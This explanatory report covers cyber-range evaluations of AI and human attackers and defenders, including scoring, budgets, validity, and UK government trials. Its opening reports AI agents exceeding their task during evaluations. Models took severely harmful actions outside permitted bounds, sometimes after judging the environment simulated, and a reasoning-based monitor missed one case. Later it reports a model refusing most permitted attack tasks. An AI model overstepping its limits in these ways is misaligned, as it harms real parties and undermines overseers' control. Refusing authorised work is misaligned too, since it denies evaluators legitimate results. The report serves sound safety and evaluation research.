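AISI also introduced live monitoring, designed to flag or block actions outside the agent's remit as they happen. Anthropic's experience suggests that a monitor's effectiveness depends on what it examines. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents, those that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. AISI's alert came from network traffic, which the agent's explanations couldn't affect, but it came three days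 after the activity began.

AISI also changed how it designs evaluations. It committed to assuming that a capable model may go beyond its task, limiting in advance what the model could do if it did, and checking that each task can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic showed why the last check is worthwhile by giving models a capture-the-flag challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates are for a task with no permitted solution, but AISI's agents had sometimes misbehaved even on a task that could be solved as intended.

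Anthropic makes similar recommendations to its partners and adds two. Before an evaluation starts, the partner should have the model try to escape from the sandbox, offline and under close supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. The prompt should also state limits as instructions. If someone has misconfigured the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be fictional, but "You should not access the internet" still applies.

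Instructions of this kind are easy to add and worth having, but they work only if the model follows them. AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

### Should a range have internet access?

Real attackers use the internet to download tools and read documentation, and some reach a company through its software suppliers. A model tested without these options may perform worse than it would for a criminal. This is a serious problem for a body like AISI, which exists to discover dangerous abilities before the public has access to them.

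But AISI opened the connection for the fairly narrow purpose of letting agents download the tools they needed. Organisers can install many of those tools in the range beforehand, or allow downloads from chosen sites. A list of permitted sites would not be enough, because GitHub and PyPI are ordinary places to get software and are also where Mythos 5 did its most worrying work. The controls would have to let agents download from such sites but block them from posting anything.

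Attacks through suppliers are harder to reproduce inside a range, because the organisers would have to imitate the outside sites and the people who use them. AISI and Anthropic both used simulations to study their incidents and had difficulty interpreting the results. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the findings to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway, because Mythos 5 readily assumed that real people were simulated too.

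Tests in a closed range are also much easier to repeat. Websites change and moderators delete accounts, so two models tested a month apart on the open internet don't face quite the same task. In AISI's case, the success of an attack depended partly on how one volunteer responded to a stranger's code.

An open connection is more dangerous when the range is realistic. Designers fill ranges with believable companies, staff and websites so that the test resembles real work, and Anthropic points out that looking realistic therefore doesn't prove a target is real. This confusion does no harm on a closed network, but on an open one a convincing fictional company can lead an agent to a real one, as happened with Opus 4.7.

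On balance, a closed range with the necessary tools inside is the better default, with exceptions for tests that need an outside connection. Anthropic's policy for these exceptions is to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. Tests of defence should seldom need an exception, since the defender protects machines already in the range.

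## How is performance in a range turned into a score?

A range can record every command, alert and network connection in a run. To compare two people or two agents, organisers have to reduce this record to a few numbers, and the numbers they choose can change who ranks higher. In one simulated exercise described below, a beginner who failed scored twice as high as an expert who succeeded.

### Flags, steps and machines

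The simplest measure is the number of flags captured, but it doesn't show how players captured them. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Trainee Performance in Cyber Range Exercises* (Andreolini, Colacino and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a player who has gained an administrator's rights. The flag count is the same whether a player succeeds quickly and quietly, by noisy trial and error that a real company would have noticed, or by following traces that an earlier player left behind.

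Counting the steps completed along a known path gives credit for partial progress. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten runs and finished three times. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. If only finished runs counted, it would have scored zero, the same as a model that got stuck at step two.

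But some steps are much harder than others, so a lead of six steps may be large or small. A subject that gets stuck early also never attempts the later steps. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck among the ordinary computers, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could attack the industrial part. And designers can only count steps along a route they know, which is a problem in a range like Zero Energy, where they planted no route.

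The number of compromised hosts can score both attackers and defenders, with fewer being better for defenders, and it doesn't depend on a planned route. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that simulators usually count compromised hosts only at the end of each step. If the attacker takes a third machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the simulator counts two. The paper instead uses the highest number at any point in the step, which is three.

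A host count also treats all machines alike. In a fast version of the CAGE 2 network, Bates and colleagues compared defenders trained on the standard rewards with defenders trained on a simpler reward for keeping the attacker contained. Against defenders trained on the simpler reward, the attacker held slightly fewer machines on average (1.29, compared with 1.41) and gained high-level access in the enterprise subnet far less often. However, it disrupted the most important server 0.28 times per run, compared with 0.03 under the standard rewards. Which defender is better therefore depends on what the organisation most needs to protect.

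Averages can also hide bad runs. In roughly the worst 5% of runs, the attacker held 3.11 machines against the defenders with the better average and 2.02 against the others. Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards partly because such rewards reduce risk, which fits their results in Yawning Titan but not this result.

### Scoring the route

An instructor usually wants to know how a trainee worked as well as how far they got. In the framework of Andreolini and colleagues, the instructor draws a reference graph of the states the trainee should reach, linked by the actions that lead from one to the next. Monitoring software then builds a second graph from the trainee's commands, web browsing and network activity. An action that matches the reference takes the trainee to the expected state. Any other action leads to an error state attached to the step the trainee should have taken.

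One score measures how closely the two graphs match. If *V*ᵣ is the set of states in the reference graph and *V*ᵤ the set in the trainee's graph, the match between states is

*ν* = 1 − |*V*ᵤ △ *V*ᵣ| / |*V*ᵤ ∪ *V*ᵣ|

Here △ gives the states that appear in only one of the graphs, and ∪ gives the states that appear in at least one. The result is the fraction of these combined states that appear in both graphs. A trainee who reaches all three expected states but also enters two error states gets 3/5, or 0.6. The framework does the same calculation for actions and averages the two results.

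Another score depends half on how much of the exercise the trainee completed and half on how much of the allotted time was left at the end. The route the trainee took does not affect it.

The researchers tried the scores on a computer science student, a junior penetration tester (someone whom companies pay to break into their systems) and a senior one. Each cell below gives the score for progress and speed, then the score for matching the reference path:

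| Exercise | Student | Junior tester | Senior tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web attacks | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.75 |
| Penetration testing | 0.21 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.87 |
| Red-team exercise | 0 / 0 | 0.08 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.87 |

Both testers finished the web exercise, so a flag count would have given them the same score. The path score separates them because the junior tester made more mistakes. In the red-team exercise, the senior tester reached every goal but still lost points for leaving the reference path, which makes little sense in an exercise where attackers are free to choose their methods. All the rankings are as expected, but they come from only three people with very different levels of experience, so they are weak evidence that the scores could separate people of similar skill.

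A trainee may also find a valid route that the instructor never thought of. The software detects that the trainee has reached the goal and reconstructs the route, but it can't distinguish the useful actions from the failed attempts, so the instructor has to review them.

Path scores measure skill less well as the network grows. In *Evaluating Trainees in Large Cyber Exercises* (2024), Artioli, Andreolini and colleagues simulated a lab with 50 machines. A beginner who wandered along a longer route and failed scored 0.07, twice the 0.035 of an expert who took the shortest route and finished. This happens because a large reference graph contains many approved routes, and an efficient attacker uses very little of it.

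One way to score performance is to grade the work on each machine separately and judge the route between machines by its length. When this was tried on a simulated expert and a simulated beginner, the expert got 1 for the route and the beginner got 0. Both trainees were random walks in a program, so nobody has shown that the method works for people.

Braghin, Cimato and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Monitoring and Evaluation of Trainees’ Activities in Cyber Ranges*, also score trainees by how far their actions depart from an expected sequence. *ACTING* (2026) describes a platform that links several ranges and combines many measures, including quiz answers and requests for hints, into one total. A single total makes it easy to rank teams, but two trainees with the same total may need different teaching.

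### Security against availability

Organisers often measure how long defenders take to detect and contain an attack. The time to detect runs from the first compromise until the defender notices it, and the time to contain runs until the attacker can do no more harm. An attack that nobody notices has no detection time. If organisers leave such attacks out of the average, a team that catches one attack in ten, after five minutes, looks faster than a team that catches all ten in an average of twenty minutes, so organisers also need to report the share of missed attacks.

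Another weakness of containment time is that it rewards defenders for disconnecting everything, which is the quickest way to contain an attack. Organisers therefore measure availability too, for example by checking every few minutes whether the website loads and email arrives. A defender scored only on availability would get full marks even if they did nothing while an attacker quietly copied files.

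Defence exercises combine the two. Locked Shields, for instance, gives teams points for keeping services running as well as for resisting attacks.

A learning agent needs a single number to improve, so researchers usually add up the losses. In the approach that Nyberg and colleagues use, the defender's total cost over a run of *T* steps has this general form:

*C* = Σₜ Σᵢ [*cᵢxᵢ*(*t*) + *dᵢyᵢ*(*t*)]

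The sums run over every step *t* from 1 to *T* and every machine *i*. The variable *xᵢ*(*t*) is 1 if the attacker controls the machine at that step and 0 otherwise, and *cᵢ* is the resulting loss. Similarly, *yᵢ*(*t*) is 1 if the defender has taken the machine out of service, and *dᵢ* is the loss from that disruption. A lower total is better.

Suppose a run lasts two hours, or 240 steps, on a network with the payroll and file servers from the first section. The penalty for the payroll server is 7 per step if the attacker controls it and 2.5 if the defender has isolated it. For the file server, the penalties are 4 and 2. The network also has four office computers, each with made-up penalties of 2 and 1.

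If nobody intervenes, the attacker takes an office computer after 40 steps, the file server after 100 and the payroll server after 160, and keeps all three. Assume that isolating a machine ends the attacker's control of it. Three defenders then do as follows:

| Defender | Loss from compromise | Loss from disruption | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1,520 | 0 | 1,520 |
| Isolates every machine at the start | 0 | 2,040 | 2,040 |
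| Isolates the first compromised computer after 20 steps, and the file server for 30 steps by mistake | 40 | 240 | 280 |

The second defender stops the attack completely but gets the worst score, because cutting off all six machines carries a penalty of 8.5 per step, or 2,040 over 240 steps. The third defender lets the attacker in for ten minutes and raises a false alarm, but does far better than the other two. Nyberg and colleagues saw a milder version of the second defender's problem in Crate. Their hand-written defender blocked the attacker effectively, but it reacted to every alert and so received a high penalty for lost availability.

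The ranking depends on the penalties. If the penalty for compromise were 35% higher in this example, doing nothing would score worse than isolating everything. Whoever sets the penalties has to decide how many hours without a payroll server are as bad as an hour with an intruder on it, and organisations will reasonably disagree.

Expressing penalties in money can make them less arbitrary. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) proposes adding the cost of all breaches to the cost of all defences, for companies and competitions alike. Researchers can then compare results from different exercises, although they still have to estimate what a breach in an imaginary company would have cost. *ADAPTD* (2026) penalises the defender for reinstalling systems that the attacker had never compromised, and it also limits blocking. The limit removes the need to set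 a penalty for each blocked connection.

### Repeated runs and uncertainty

The same agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so testers repeat the run and report the percentage of runs that succeed. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs on The Last Ones, or 30%. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, or 100%. Both figures are estimates of the models' true success rates, because another set of runs could easily have turned out differently.

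A confidence interval shows how far off the figure might be. The Wilson interval suits small numbers of runs. For an observed success rate *p* in *n* runs, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10 runs, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. Mythos Preview might succeed one time in nine or more than half the time.

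For 12 successes in 12 runs, the Wilson interval is about 76% to 100%. A simpler formula found in many textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives exactly 100% with no uncertainty, which can't be right after a dozen runs. Raising the lower end of the Wilson interval to 95% would take 73 successes in 73 runs.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Opus 4.6 had no full successes in its ten runs on The Last Ones, which gives an interval of 0% to 28% that overlaps with Mythos Preview's. If the two models were equally good and three of the 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten.

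These intervals cover only the chance variation between repeated runs of one test in one range. They don't measure how well the model would do on another network.

Testers sometimes report success in at least one of *k* tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 30% and five tries, that is 83%. Uncertainty about *p* makes this result uncertain too, and the Wilson interval for Mythos Preview corresponds to a chance of between 43% and 99% over five tries.

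This measure suits an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. It would overstate the skill of a defender, who has to succeed every time. A defender who stops 90% of attacks has only a 35% chance of stopping ten in a row (0.9¹⁰). The formula also fails when the tries are not independent. If an agent always gets stuck at the same firewall, more tries won't help. Tries can also affect each other, as in AISI's July incident, when later agents used material that earlier ones had left online.

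### Why the budget belongs with the score

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget. For language models, testers often set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs with a budget of 100 million tokens per run, but would have had no successes if AISI had stopped each run at 20 million.

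The score also depends on how testers divide the token budget. Ten attempts at 10 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt at 100 million, but on this range all ten would have failed. Testers who report "one success in ten tries" therefore need to state the budget per try as well as the total.

Low token budgets can also distort the apparent rate of progress. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the growth trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. The estimates are also limited by the length of the test tasks. AISI's longest tasks take people up to 12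 hours, and when models solved nearly all of them, AISI could not tell how much longer a task those models could handle.

Time limits affect defence scores in the same way. Nyberg and colleagues ran each test for two hours because their automated attacker needed about that long to reach its goals on an undefended network. In a much shorter run, a defender that did nothing would have looked better than it was.

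A larger token budget can raise the success rate without giving better value. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Each doubling therefore took twice as many additional tokens as the one before for about the same gain. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For example, ten attempts at $10 each, with three successes, cost about $33 per success.

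Cost per success is high at very small budgets because hardly any runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra money is spent on runs that have already gone wrong. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Thesis9 estimates $50 and 5 hours 18 minutes for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, but that was the quickest of the 12 runs, so it is a best case and not a cost per success.

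### Scoring attack and defence by cost

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, propose scoring attack and defense agents by what they achieve for a given amount of money. They used 39 capture-the-flag challenges from the Cybench collection for attack, and 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a contest in which players search the logs of a recorded attack, for defense. A wrong answer to a Boss of the SOC question reveals a hint, which reduces the points available for a later correct one.

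The agents tried every task three times. In most tests, a program ended an attempt once it had cost $2.10, and the agents didn't know about this limit. The costs include model use and paid online lookups, but not servers or human analysts' time.

| Model | Attack challenges solved | Cost per solve | Defence points earned | Cost per 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 81.0% | $6.76 |
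| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | 73.0% | $5.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 93.9% | $2.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | $0.42 | 91.4% | $4.70 |

GPT-5.5 was the best attacker in the study, but it cost more than twice as much per defence point as Opus 4.8. A ranking based on attack alone would be a poor guide for a company buying a defender.

A ratio such as cost per solve can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per solve in the table because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts at the attack challenges, and a refusal costs almost nothing. In a later test, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2%.

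The published costs per solve also appear to be about three times too high. DeepSeek v4 Pro's attack run cost $64.58 in total. At a limit of $0.75 per attempt, one pass through its 38 challenges could have cost at most $28.50, so the total must cover all three passes. But the researchers divided it by the average number of solves in a single pass. By Irregular's definition, GPT-5.5 would cost about $0.39 per success instead of $1.16. The comparisons between models still hold because every model made three passes.

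To measure the effect of a larger budget, the researchers rescored the finished runs, counting any that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure. Spending beyond that limit had raised Opus 4.8's attack score by 18.8 percentage points but its defence score by only 2.6. The researchers conclude that spending helps attackers more reliably, and that defenders depend more on choosing the right searches.

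The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-5.5 shows the opposite pattern, gaining 2.6 points in attack and 6.9 in defence. The best support comes from DeepSeek v4 Flash, whose score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9% when the researchers reran it on the defence questions with twice the budget.

Models may earn some of the defence points without investigating. When Kassianik and colleagues took away the logs and every other tool, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. The contest has been public since 2017, so the models may have seen the answers in training.

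The defence questions also leave out the hardest part of a control task, because the attack is already over. A slow answer gives the attacker no extra time, and a wrong one doesn't take a payroll server offline. To score a defender this way on a live range, researchers would have to add the cost of running the agent to the losses from compromise and disruption.

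## What makes a range a valid test of a capability?

A score in a cyber range describes what one subject did on one network. People usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it, such as that a trainee could handle a real intrusion or that a model could attack a company. Psychologists have a similar problem when they test something they can't observe directly, such as personality, so they ask whether the test has construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing the test is meant to measure.

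Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The papers came from general conferences on machine learning and language, so the percentages don't describe cyber ranges, but a range can have the same weaknesses.

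### Does the score measure the skill it names?

A range can leave out part of the skill, such as when the attacker starts with a foothold and never has to break in. A score can also reflect something other than the skill. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's low attack score in the study by Kassianik and colleagues mostly reflected how often the model refused.

Combining different skills in one score can also hide a weakness in one of them. Booz Allen averages a model's score for finding weaknesses in compiled software with its score for progress through a live network. A model that scored 80 on the first and 20 on the second would get the same average as a model that scored 50 on both, despite being much worse at moving through a network. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a skill separately.

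Researchers can check validity statistically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard criteria. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability give related results, so two ranges meant to test defence should rank the same teams in a similar order. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities give less closely related results. The results of Kassianik and colleagues are weak evidence of discriminant validity, since their best attacker was not their best defender. But these checks need many subjects and several ranges, and AISI had only two ranges in spring 2026.

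A simpler check for learning agents is to compare them with a program that chooses actions at random. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that applied reinforcement learning to security. They judged that 15 papers had not clearly shown that the trained agent beat such a baseline, and that another 18 had shown it only in part. In their own experiment, agents altered records of malware's behaviour until a detector classified it as harmless. Random choices already worked well, so much of the agents' apparent skill came from the list of actions the designers had given them.

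### Does the result repeat?

A test is reliable if repeating it gives similar results. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps on The Last Ones, but the blog post *Security Jujitsu* notes that its best run reached 22 steps and its worst 11. A single run could therefore have given either result.

With reinforcement learning, the training also varies. Two agents trained by the same method can behave differently because each starts from random settings and explores at random. Testing one trained agent a thousand times shows how reliable that agent is, but not whether the method usually produces a good one. McFadden and colleagues found no discussion of repeated training in 38 of the 66 papers. They recommend training at least five agents, and preferably 20 or more.

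Repeating a test can't reveal a fault in the range itself. Thesis9 reports that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy, and further runs on the same set-up would have had the same error.

### Does the result carry over to other networks?

The Cardiff defender's score collapsed when Ramamurthy and Dhir changed the order in which it saw the machines. The usual test for such overfitting is to generate many networks and keep some of them out of training, but all the networks share the limits of their generator. An attacker that succeeds on unseen networks from Skandylas and Asplund's generator may still have learned to exploit only the few weaknesses that the generator uses.

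The opponent and the timing can matter as much as the network. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in a fast version of CAGE 2 and then changed one condition. Zero is the best possible score:

| Training condition | Score under the same condition | Changed condition | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender moves first | −17.2 | Attacker moves first | −72.7 |
| Attacker moves first | −15.8 | Defender moves first | −21.0 |
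| B-Line attacker | −19.0 | Meander attacker | −104.1 |
| Meander attacker | −61.0 | B-Line attacker | −79.0 |

The effect of turn order is especially worrying because real attackers and defenders don't take turns. Training on a mixture of conditions helped only partly. When the turn order was random, a defender that had trained on random orders did worse (−24.6) than one that had always trained with the attacker moving first (−18.3). A defender trained against both attackers did much better than each specialist did against the attacker it hadn't trained on. But against a mixture of the two attackers, the defender trained on both scored −60.2, about the same as the B-Line specialist's −61.4.

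Whether a result carries over to a real network depends partly on the range's fidelity. A range has to include whatever affects which actions work, but it doesn't have to copy everything else. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained agents to find weaknesses in websites that didn't filter what visitors typed. The agents found 89% of the weaknesses on similar test sites but only 30% on sites that did filter it, so leaving out this one ordinary safeguard roughly tripled their score. Agents trained on both kinds of site found 41% of the weaknesses on the filtered ones.

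Organisations that buy or build ranges have tried to judge fidelity more systematically. The US standards agency NIST and the European Cyber Security Organisation both publish checklists of features. Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* that a checklist shows whether a range has a feature, but not how important the feature is or how well it works. Their method rates a range on ten weighted criteria, including realism, isolation and cost.

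The weights come from comparing the criteria in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a judge considers realism three times as important as isolation, and isolation twice as important as cost. A consistent judge would then consider realism six times as important as cost, and the three weights would be 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The range's overall rating is

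*R* = Σᵢ *wᵢsᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i* and *sᵢ* is the range's score on it, from 0 to 1. If the judge had instead called realism and cost equally important, the answers would contradict each other. The method compares the amount of contradiction with what random answers would produce, and asks for a revision if the ratio is above 10%.

This check detects only contradictions, so it misses errors that a judge makes consistently. Kampourakis and colleagues also had ChatGPT 5 play a panel of four experts instead of asking real ones. This is quick, but four roles played by one model are likely to share its mistakes. The rating also describes only how well a platform suits a purpose, in this case training people to protect critical infrastructure, so a platform with an excellent rating can still host a badly designed test.

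### Does the range still separate the best subjects?

A test is saturated once the best subjects nearly always pass it, because it no longer shows which of them is better. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its collection of self-contained tasks is nearly saturated. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

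When two models almost always pass a test, a tie is weak evidence that they are equally capable. Such saturation complicates an argument reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), in which some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks. Zero Energy has a similar limitation. It separates GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI says never solved it, but not from GPT-6.2 Astra.

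Harder tests are the obvious solution. The security company Irregular has a collection called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

FrontierCyber clearly separates the two models, Sol and Astra, and leaves room for better models to score higher. Its difficulty labels are less convincing, because Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones.

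AISI's token limit is another way to keep scores below the maximum. Without it, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit makes the models look weaker than they are, but AISI accepts this so that it can compare results over time.

### What can distort a score?

Eight common problems affect scores in fairly predictable ways:

| Problem | Usual effect | Check |
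|---|---|---|
| The designer planted a route to the target | Attackers score too high | Add tests with no planted route |
| Nobody is defending the network | Attackers score too high | Run the same range with and without defenders |
| Noisy behaviour has no penalty | Attackers score too high | Record alerts, then deduct points or end the run |
| There are no users or everyday traffic | Defenders score too high | Repeat the test with simulated users |
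| The subject trained on the test network | The score is too high | Test on networks kept out of training |
| The subject remembers or looks up the solution | The score is too high | Use unpublished scenarios and block internet access |
| An earlier run left something useful behind | Later runs score too high | Reset the range and prevent changes outside it |
| The budget is too small | The score is too low | Raise the budget until the score stops improving |

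A planted route helps the attacker because it guarantees that there is something to find, usually a well-known weakness. Removing it makes a success more impressive but a failure harder to interpret, because people may not know whether the network has a way in until someone finds one.

Leaving defenders out of a range can greatly change the result. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker in the same scenarios with and without an AI defender. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines without the defender and none with it. Their paper, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, argues that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult because defenders improve along with attackers. But if both sides improve, the attacker's score may stay the same while its skill grows. To measure progress, testers would also need to keep an old defender and run new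 attackers against it.

A range without simulated users can distort scores in both directions. On an empty network, almost anything unusual is an attack, which makes the defender's job too easy. In the Crate range, simulated users nearly doubled the rate of false alerts. An attacker on an empty but monitored network may score too low, because there is no ordinary activity to hide in.

Memorised solutions are hard to rule out for language models, whose training data includes much of the public internet. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the originals were in their training data. To avoid this, test designers can keep some tasks private. They can also put a unique string of characters in their files, which makes it easier to detect whether the files are in training data.

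Another useful check is to remove the evidence the subject is supposed to need. GPT-5.5 still earned more than half the points on the Boss of the SOC questions without the logs. Agents may also look up answers during the test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded their agents retrieving published solutions.

Leftovers from earlier runs create a different kind of shortcut. Agents used them in AISI's July incident. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model saved time by using another model's progress. Organisers who suspect this can compare early runs with later ones, or repeat a few runs on a newly built copy of the range.

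### Why passing and failing are different kinds of evidence

If an attacker completes a range even once without a shortcut, it is capable of doing so under those conditions. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, partly for statistical reasons. An attacker that succeeds in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Testers would need 59 consecutive failures to rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

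Those 59 failures would still apply to only one set-up, and their cause might have little to do with the subject's skill. The budget is often the cause. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve AISI's sixth long task with 2.5 million tokens, but it solved the task on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

Poor tools can have the same effect. On Booz Allen's index, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th out of 18 models with a score of 13. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, it rivalled the leader, Claude Mythos, once Booz Allen connected it to an attack harness, software that gives a model hacking tools and keeps it working on the task. The low score therefore understated what Sonnet 5 could do with the harness. This doesn't show that the two models are equally capable, since Mythos might also have improved with the same harness.

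The third possibility is an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, as when Mythos Preview got stuck among the ordinary computers in Cooling Tower before it reached the industrial equipment. Testers can look for such cases by reading the records of failed runs and noting where each one stopped, a kind of error analysis that Bean and colleagues recommend for all benchmarks. It also helps to test models both with and without login credentials, as Booz Allen does. A model that fails only without credentials probably has trouble getting in, whereas one that fails either way has some other difficulty.

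Defenders' results call for more caution, since a defender can succeed merely because the attacker is weak. Ramamurthy and Dhir's defender got one of its best scores on a 1,000-host network where the attacker performed poorly. A successful defence is evidence that the defender can stop that attacker on that network, so it is more convincing if the same attacker regularly beats other competent defenders.

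### Do artificial ranges say anything about real networks?

A range contains only what its designers thought of and had time to build. Real networks also contain forgotten equipment, odd exceptions made for one department and staff who ignore warnings. Most of the problems in the table above also make subjects look better than they are. A 30% success rate in a range may therefore be of little use in estimating the chance of a successful attack on any particular company.

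The 30% figure can't be converted into such a chance, but it can support a more modest conclusion. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access. This is a lower bound, because a larger budget or better tools could reveal more ability. The conclusion applies only to networks like the one tested, and AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

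How much it matters that a range has no defenders depends on how many real networks are weakly defended. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of simultaneous red-team tests at a government services body and a water company. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the red team gained high-level control at both. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) adds that staff at one organisation disconnected infected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real alerts and nobody responded. A range without defenders models the second organisation fairly well but the first poorly.

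Tests on live systems also have limits. Operational tests of cyber tools, which frequently accompany major military exercises, are often restricted in scope, duration and resources, and further constrained for safety and security (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2015). CISA's comparison is unusual because two real organisations faced the same kind of attack at the same time, but they differed in many ways, so it is hard to say how much any one difference mattered. In a range, researchers can add a defender or simulated users and leave everything else unchanged.

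Ranges are therefore better than live systems for finding out what causes a result, but worse for checking whether the result matters outside the range. Two British government trials in 2026 provide some evidence on whether results matter outside the range.

### The British government's trials on its own systems

In the first trial, staff from nine government organisations used AI models to search the government's publicly available source code for weaknesses. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month, at a cost of £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The organisations already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place, but some were new. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

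These code searches are good evidence that models can find real weaknesses that nobody planted, but weaker evidence about ranges, because the models read code and did not have to move through a running network. Human experts designed the searches and checked the results. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the models missed, so there is no success rate to compare with a range score.

The Coordination Centre also concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it, and that many leading and near-leading models scan code about equally well if the process is well designed. But some ranges show very large differences between models. A range ranking may therefore be a poor guide to which model a government department should use to scan code, even if it is accurate for attacks on networks.

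The second trial was more like a range. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of AISI's research platform, with the same detection systems as the original but no real data. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's information.

AISI used three methods. A model reviewed the source code, an agent explored the running system on its own, and a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action. The second and third methods both uncovered a previously unknown flaw in how the platform kept its users apart. Exploiting it took five steps and gave the attacker access to other users' work and data. One model found this attack for less than £150 in tokens.

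AISI compares the skills involved to those it tests in its ranges. Since nobody had planted the route, the trial is some evidence that models can also carry out multi-step attacks outside artificial networks. But it involved only one organisation, and AISI does not report how often the models failed. Neither trial compared the models' range scores with their performance on the real systems, which would be the most direct test of whether the scores predict that performance.

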